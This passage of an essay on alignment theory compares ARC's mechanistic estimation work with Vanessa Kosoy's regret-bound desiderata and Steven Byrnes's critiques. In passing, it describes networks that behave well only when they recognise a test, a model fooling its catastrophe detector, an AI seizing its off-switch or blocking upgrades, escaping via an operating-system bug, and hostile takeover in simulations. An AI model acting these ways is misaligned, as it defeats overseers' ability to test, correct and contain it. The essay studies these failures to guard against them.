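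Demski answered that the builder can run such an experiment as a move in the game, and can return to a rejected idea if the alternatives look worse. The builder can also argue that a failure is too unlikely to matter. If a plan fails only when ten coins all land tails, the chance of failure is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic, but with a billion coins the chance is small enough to ignore. Turner partly conceded, saying he was criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it, not the ideal version. Demski still doubted that evidence from today's systems would carry over to much more capable ones.

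The defence works better for Demski's version than for ARC's. In the 2021 game, the breaker wins with any plausible case, however improbable, so a builder can't reply that ten tails are unlikely. Turner's objection therefore still applies to the strict worst-case rule. Whether the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends on how much warning researchers would get before a strategy failed.

### ARC's turn to formal targets

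Later work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) begins with a mathematical condition. In 2022, ARC published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, about estimating a quantity by reasoning from its structure without a full proof. Such reasoning typically treats two events as independent until someone points out a connection between them. But according to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, ARC had no standard for deciding when such an estimate was good enough. In 2025, it adopted the standard that an estimator should do at least as well as random sampling.

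Researchers want such an estimator because the worst failures may be too rare to find by testing. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ tries to estimate the risk. If researchers can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can estimate the three probabilities with about 3 million samples and multiply them.

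ARC calls its target the matching sampling principle. It is a conjecture that every network architecture has an estimator $G$ that meets a certain standard. The estimator reads the network's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$ of their structure, which may be about as long as the weights themselves and need not make sense to a human. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the network's output, where $c$ fixes the question and $x$ is a random input. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator must satisfy

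$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

and take no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, the estimator has to match the accuracy of 10,000 samples in about the time it takes to run them.

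ARC's first version had no $c$, so the explanation could state the average output and the estimator could copy it. As with Kosoy's password game, this counterexample led to a change in the desideratum. ARC began requiring one explanation to serve for many randomly chosen questions.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Informally, it must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs, and a rough argument from its structure suggests an average output of 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, until it had a structural reason to expect the same output elsewhere. This is a sensible precaution against a network that behaves well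 only when it recognises a test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network.

Cryptography raises a further difficulty. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's weights could hide their structure in this way, reading them would be hopeless in the worst case. Michael Winer of ARC says the plan is to avoid this problem by watching training and recording structure as it forms. Under a second version of the principle, finding an explanation must therefore take no longer than training the network did, up to a constant factor. ARC still looks for counterexamples, but now to formal targets as well as algorithms.

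### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function to each result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a randomly weighted network's average output over random inputs without running the network.

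The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It summarises the distribution with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more orders takes more computation but gives a better estimate. In a network 256 units wide, ignoring constant factors, the squared error is about 1 in 65,000 with the first two orders and about 1 in 17 million with the first three.

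For a network of width $n$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reduces this to $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions between them, and an $\varepsilon^2$ no larger than about $1/n^2$. For larger $\varepsilon^2$, they proved only that they could match sampling.

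*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports experiments on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256. ARC's algorithms beat sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was even greater for rare events. Sampling $N$ inputs is almost useless for estimating a probability far below $1/N$, but with similar computation the new method sometimes came within 30 per cent of the right answer for probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. On real hardware the algorithms are often slower than sampling, because ARC has made no serious attempt to optimise them.

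The result depends on the weights being random. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would not track them. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, where the inductive step would update the explanation after each training step. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into useful advice for an estimator.

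Even a perfect estimator would not make an AI safe by itself. Someone has to define catastrophe before the estimator can estimate its risk, and a model smarter than the detector that applies the definition could fool that detector. Winer calls the question of what to align a system to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. The matching sampling principle is therefore a desideratum for a safety tool and, unlike a regret bound on what the user values, doesn't specify what the AI should do.

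The present methods also break down as networks get deeper. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* opens this problem to outsiders through a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. Contestants estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed computing budget, using any method they like and as much help from language models as they want. ARC sees this as a chance to make progress by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", which would have been difficult with failure stories. The second phase used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep and closed to submissions on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

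Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, says the programme rests on two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. His 2021 estimate was 25–50 per cent, but that was for a strategy that looked sound on paper, whereas the new one requires methods that work on trained networks and real data before that deadline. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

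## Judging whether either method makes progress

Kosoy and ARC both produce theorems now. Anyone with the right training can check whether a theorem is true, but judging whether it brings safe AI closer is harder. Kosoy's 2021 proposal for a safety condition is a good test case because it comes with an algorithm and Byrnes criticised it in detail.

### Does the proved condition amount to safety?

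In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, Kosoy proposed that an AI should not make things worse, judged by the user's own beliefs, than if the user handled them alone. She calls this the Hippocratic principle. If a user can either run such an AI or keep thinking about other designs, running it is at least as good, judged by those same beliefs.

To state this formally, let $\upsilon$ be a possible universe and $\zeta$ the AI's prior over universes. Let $U_\upsilon$ be the value the user can expect in that universe when acting alone, and $A_\upsilon$ the value when the AI is in charge. At whatever point someone measures the outcome, the AI must satisfy

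$$\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\big[\max(0,\;U_\upsilon - A_\upsilon)\big]\le \epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$. Gains in one universe cannot pay for losses in another. Suppose there are two equally likely universes, and the AI raises the value by 10 in one and lowers it by 2 in the other. The user gains 4 on average, but the left-hand side is 1, so the AI breaks the rule unless $\epsilon$ is at least 1.

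An AI that always hands control back to the user meets this condition but is useless. Kosoy therefore wants the AI to do as much good as it can within the constraint. She outlined an algorithm called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning to show that such an AI could be useful.

The user and the AI share one output channel, such as a keyboard, and the AI decides at each step which of them types. The user regularly reports a timeline, which gives the chances that they will have succeeded or failed after an hour, a day or a month of carrying on alone. By watching, the AI learns what the user tends to do and how the user will later rate the results. It can't just aim for the most optimistic reports, because drugging the user or hacking the report form would also produce those. Kosoy counts any such corruption as failing the task.

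The AI uses quantilization, a weakened form of optimization. It samples a few plans from the user's policy and chooses the one it expects to lead to the best report. Suppose the user alone has a 1 per cent chance of disaster in the next hour. If the AI samples five plans, the chance that at least one is disastrous is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 4.9 per cent. Even if the AI rates disastrous plans above all others, the risk is no higher than that, provided its model of the user is accurate, whereas an unrestricted optimizer might pick a disastrous plan every time.

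Whether the extra risk is worth taking depends on the gain. If the user would have a 20 per cent chance of eventually succeeding after an hour alone without disaster, the overall chance of success is 19.8 per cent. With the AI choosing, the hour passes without disaster at least 95.1 per cent of the time, so the chance of success afterwards has to exceed 20.8 per cent. If the AI can raise it to 25 per cent, the overall chance is at least 23.8 per cent and the AI should take over. If the user's chance after an hour alone without disaster is already 97 per cent, no improvement could make up for the added risk, and the AI should not take over.

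The hour matters because people attempting something very hard often expect to fail eventually but rarely soon. With an 80 per cent chance of eventual failure, sampling five plans for the whole project gives no useful bound. After a single hour, the user is probably still uncorrupted, so a more hopeful report is probably genuine and the AI can repeat the process. But the risks add up, and ten such hours could carry a total risk of about 40 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the user alone. The gain from each hour therefore has to outweigh that hour's extra risk.

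All of this relies on the user's forecasts. If the user reports a 1 per cent risk and the true risk is 20 per cent, sampling five plans could raise the true risk to 67 per cent. A commenter pointed out that the scheme needs humans with convenient properties such as good calibration. Kosoy agreed, but noted that each of her schemes has assumed less than the one before. An early version of her delegation scheme needed a user whose most likely action was always the best one. Delegative reinforcement learning needed a user who sometimes acts optimally and never enters a trap. The timeline scheme lets the user risk traps, as long as the user can forecast the risk. An outsider can check this progress, even if the assumptions are still too strong for any actual human.

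The guarantee also covers only what the AI does through the keyboard. If the AI exploited a bug in the operating system to send messages over the internet, the theorem would not apply. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

Even if everything works, the AI may be weaker than a less careful rival. Kosoy expects it to play chess much better than the user, by repeatedly finding positions that the user would judge good but would need luck to reach. It would still lose to an AI that just tried to win. She thinks this level of play might be good enough. Christiano rejects uncompetitive algorithms, so the same algorithm could satisfy Kosoy's desideratum and fail his test.

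### Do the proofs avoid the hard problems?

Byrnes finds this style of argument suspiciously easy. His example is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. A proof in Kosoy's style would go roughly like this: seizing the off-switch leads to a bad score, and the regret bound rules out bad scores, so the AI won't do it. Byrnes can't point to a faulty step, but whenever he thinks about an algorithm that might plausibly become AGI, proving it corrigible looks very hard. He suspects the difficulty is hidden somewhere in the short argument.

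Kosoy answers that getting to such a theorem takes a lot of work, as it does in cryptography. She considers strange failures like this one mainly to check whether she has accidentally assumed a problem away. She also thinks corrigibility means little until someone specifies what can go wrong. People want it in case the first version of an AI has flaws, but a flaw that ruins the AI's alignment could ruin its corrigibility too, so designers have to assume that something works. The Hippocratic principle assumes that the AI has reliable, though perhaps incomplete, information about the user's policy and preferences. An AI running the timeline scheme could block an upgrade only if it had a plan that the user might well have carried out anyway and that ends with the user reporting good prospects. Kosoy thinks such a plan is unlikely to exist.

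Byrnes also has a more specific objection, which concerns ontological crises, where an AI's picture of the world changes so much that the terms of its goal no longer refer to anything in it. If some type of AI scores badly in such a crisis unless it has a particular safeguard, nobody can prove a good regret bound for that type in general, so the proof has to discuss the safeguard. Existing regret proofs, including Kosoy's, look like ordinary statistical learning theory. Byrnes expects a proof for an algorithm capable of AGI to look different, if anyone ever proves one.

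Byrnes expects the worst problems to arise inside the learning process. The timeline scheme needs an AI that can predict the consequences of the user's actions better than the user can. If the user is about to type a new idea about alignment, the AI must already have had the idea and worked out its implications. Byrnes argues that inventing concepts at this level requires a learner that is rewarded for useful thoughts and plans what to think about next. Such a learner might work out that controlling its own off-switch would help it keep learning. A program that only updates a list of probabilities has no such aims, but Byrnes doubts that it could approach human ability.

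Kosoy replied that the Bayesian picture does contain this danger, in the form of malign hypotheses in the prior. A malign hypothesis predicts well enough to gain weight, then produces a harmful answer. If it produces harmful answers at random, once in 10,000 answers, it has about a 90 per cent chance of producing none in 1,000 training examples, but it is almost certain to cause harm over 100,000 uses. If deployment looks different from training, the harmful answers can all come after training. She suggests defences including shaping the prior carefully and letting the system answer only when it is confident enough or its hypotheses agree.

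Kosoy accepted the point about rewarding thoughts, and said she was trying to formalize it in a setting called Turing reinforcement learning, where the agent can run programs on an external computer. But she said she assumes a class of desiderata, and rejected the suggestion that she has a particular class of algorithms in mind. For example, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, doesn't look Bayesian but satisfies a Bayesian regret bound. She claims that any algorithm that deserves to be called reinforcement learning must satisfy such a bound for some natural prior.

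This answers the complaint about what the theorem covers, but not Byrnes's worry about how anyone would prove it. A regret bound can apply to a learner with goals of its own, but someone still has to show that those goals don't spoil its performance. A bound for a learner that invents its own concepts would be strong evidence for Kosoy's side. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) would like a similar result. *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, lists a performance bound for agents with an internal channel for running computations among the questions on which AISI knows of no prior work.

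### Do proofs carry over to real systems?

A valid security proof doesn't cover attacks outside its model. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his cryptography work, asked Christiano why the comparison with cryptography didn't make him far more pessimistic about alignment. Dai cited systems whose security analysis had failed.

Christiano wasn't sure, and said he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, though, theorists can easily describe attacks that a practical system's security model leaves out, and the attacks go unaddressed because people don't usually care much about security. He expected that someone had described hypothetical attacks on Dai's examples before anyone built them, at least where the examples had received formal scrutiny. He suggested testing this on SSH, the protocol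 for secure remote login, by comparing a theoretical model with a modern implementation. After skimming one such model, he guessed that its weaknesses were fairly obvious and that its authors knew about them.

If he is right, the breaker still has to attack the assumptions after the proof is finished. For the timeline scheme, the obvious targets are the assumptions that the user is well calibrated and that the AI can act only through the keyboard. Christiano also didn't know whether alignment behaves like cryptography, since cryptographers defend against adversaries who already exist, whereas alignment researchers are mostly trying not to create one. Before deploying an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, he would want proofs of whatever properties can be proved, tests on hostile inputs, and training runs made as bad as possible without violating the assumptions of the safety argument.

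Theorists can't yet write down the right assumptions for deep learning. Kosoy explained to Petillo that, in theory, one neural network sometimes can't feasibly learn what another computes, yet networks succeed on many real problems. Presumably the world has some structure that makes it learnable. Nobody has described that structure mathematically, except in simple cases such as networks with two or three layers.

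In her exchange with Byrnes, Kosoy went further and said that deep reinforcement learning does satisfy the kind of regret bounds she wants, but that theorists don't know how to describe the right prior or the rate of convergence. She cited a result by Allen-Zhu and colleagues on three-layer networks as a lead. Her claim may well be true, but for now it is a prediction, and engineers can't calculate anything from a bound whose prior and convergence rate are unknown.

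Kosoy told Petillo that she would want a more general theory even if somebody explained deep learning, because today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to AGI. She also wants the theory to cover humans, because she may need it to define what an AI is doing when it learns a person's values.

A general theory of intelligence is possible only if intelligence is simple enough. In a discussion of Kosoy's 2018 agenda, a commenter suggested that intelligence is a large collection of innovations, each slightly useful for a fairly broad range of tasks, much as the human body has many useful features and no simple core. Kosoy replied that the body does have a simple core, more or less a spine and jointed limbs with fingers, and that the rest is refinement. She found the commenter's view of intelligence plausible, but expected only a few of the innovations to matter for rough measures such as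 how fast a regret bound grows. Those few would be enough for her theorems, but perhaps not for predicting how a particular system will behave.

AISI wants guarantees for agents that can run on frontier-scale hardware, rather than for "theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors", idealized learners that no computer could run. It cites Kosoy's 2023 report on this problem and names two of her proposed hypothesis languages as possible starting points. Planning and regret would have to be computable in time polynomial in the length of a hypothesis's description. AISI also warns that the regret bounds from online training hold only on average, so single errors could still occur, and even one might be unacceptable in a high-stakes setting.

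### Does the order of work matter?

Even if both approaches led to a safety theorem, Byrnes expects the proofs to look different. An algorithm-first proof would spend many pages on problems such as deception and ontological crises. Kosoy also has to think of these problems, but she does so earlier, when she chooses the model, so they would hardly appear in her proof.

Christiano's account of cryptography supports starting informally. In the early days of the modern field, he says, the method amounted to telling stories about how someone might learn a secret. These stories gradually became definitions such as semantic security, which requires that an encrypted message give an efficient attacker no useful information about its contents. He concedes that most of theoretical computer science gets past this stage quickly and mostly works with precise definitions. He attributes this partly to the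 field's taste, and notes that very few people have tried his approach to alignment, so its informal stage may not have been unusually long.

Kosoy has done the breaker's work on algorithms of the kind Christiano studied. In her shortform, she looked at ways to make an AI more capable than the people it imitates, which is also the aim of iterated amplification. One way is to have the AI predict what a person would write after thinking about a problem for a very long time. But a hostile AI might take over the world during that time, and an accurate prediction would then contain whatever the hostile AI chose to write.

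It is safer to predict a short period repeatedly and pass the notes from each round to the next. But if each round has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a takeover, 1,000 rounds have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. (Kosoy gives 37 per cent, which is the chance of none.) If the AI knew whether a takeover would happen in that period, every round would turn out the same way and the total risk would fall to 0.1 per cent. So giving the AI more information about the outside world could make this scheme safer, which is not obvious.

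Kosoy first ranked as safest another method, in which many simulated copies of a person work in parallel. She retracted this because the AI would sample the outside world separately for each copy, and every sample is another chance of a takeover. Much like Christiano, she had proposed an algorithm, found a failure story and revised her view. She caught the mistake without a theorem.

### What counts as progress now?

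In January 2026, while recruiting research fellows, Kosoy described her agenda as the last good chance of solving the technical side of alignment. She argued that even successful regulation would only give researchers more time, and they would still need something to do with it. Her agenda has many problems that mathematicians could work on in parallel, but too few people to work on them.

She had earlier told Petillo that AI capable of posing an existential risk was probably several decades away. She thinks the theory is needed however soon such AI arrives, but decades would leave far more time to develop it than Christiano expects ARC to have. AI progress since that interview suggests such AI will arrive sooner than she forecast.

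Little outside assessment exists. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists, in its *Theory* section, six papers for Kosoy's agenda and five for "heuristic explanations", the line of work that includes ARC's estimators. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they specialise in almost none of the topics. Their paper counts show that both programmes are small, but not whether either is succeeding.

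Readers of Kosoy's 2023 status report disagreed about its value. One, who had recommended it to mathematicians, considered the agenda underrated. This reader wrote that many people talk about automating alignment research but hardly anyone is thinking about what the automated researchers should do, and that Kosoy's problems might be a large part of the answer. Another liked the agenda's mathematics but thought safety theory built on AIXI was overrated as a way to reduce existential risk, compared with agendas that rely on automating research.

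Since then, AI has started to produce research-level proofs in large numbers. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

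After the success of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, in 2024, Kosoy wrote that good enough proof assistants would "supercharge" research on the mathematical foundations of agency and might make the difference between success and failure. But she stressed that much of the work is a search for the right formalizations, and she expected the benefit to last only until proofs stopped being the bottleneck. She was sceptical that AI would help much with research ideas, though she could imagine it reviewing literature.

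If AI makes proofs much easier to produce, choosing what to prove becomes a larger share of the work. An AI prover might have refuted the regret bound in the password game within minutes, then tested dozens of replacements. It would be less help in judging whether it is realistic to assume that an advisor never enters a trap, because a proof checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. ARC's estimation targets are formal enough that an AI prover could help with them too. Christiano's failure stories are harder to hand over to an AI, since he uses his own judgment to decide when a story is plausible enough.

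Commenters objected that research on proof assistants would also improve general-purpose models and so bring dangerous AI closer. Kosoy answered that she meant a hypothetical safety-conscious project that kept its techniques private, and that she did not consider Google's parent company a responsible actor. One commenter doubted that such a project could afford enough computing power unless it was part of a large company, and thought the ideas would probably spread from there anyway.
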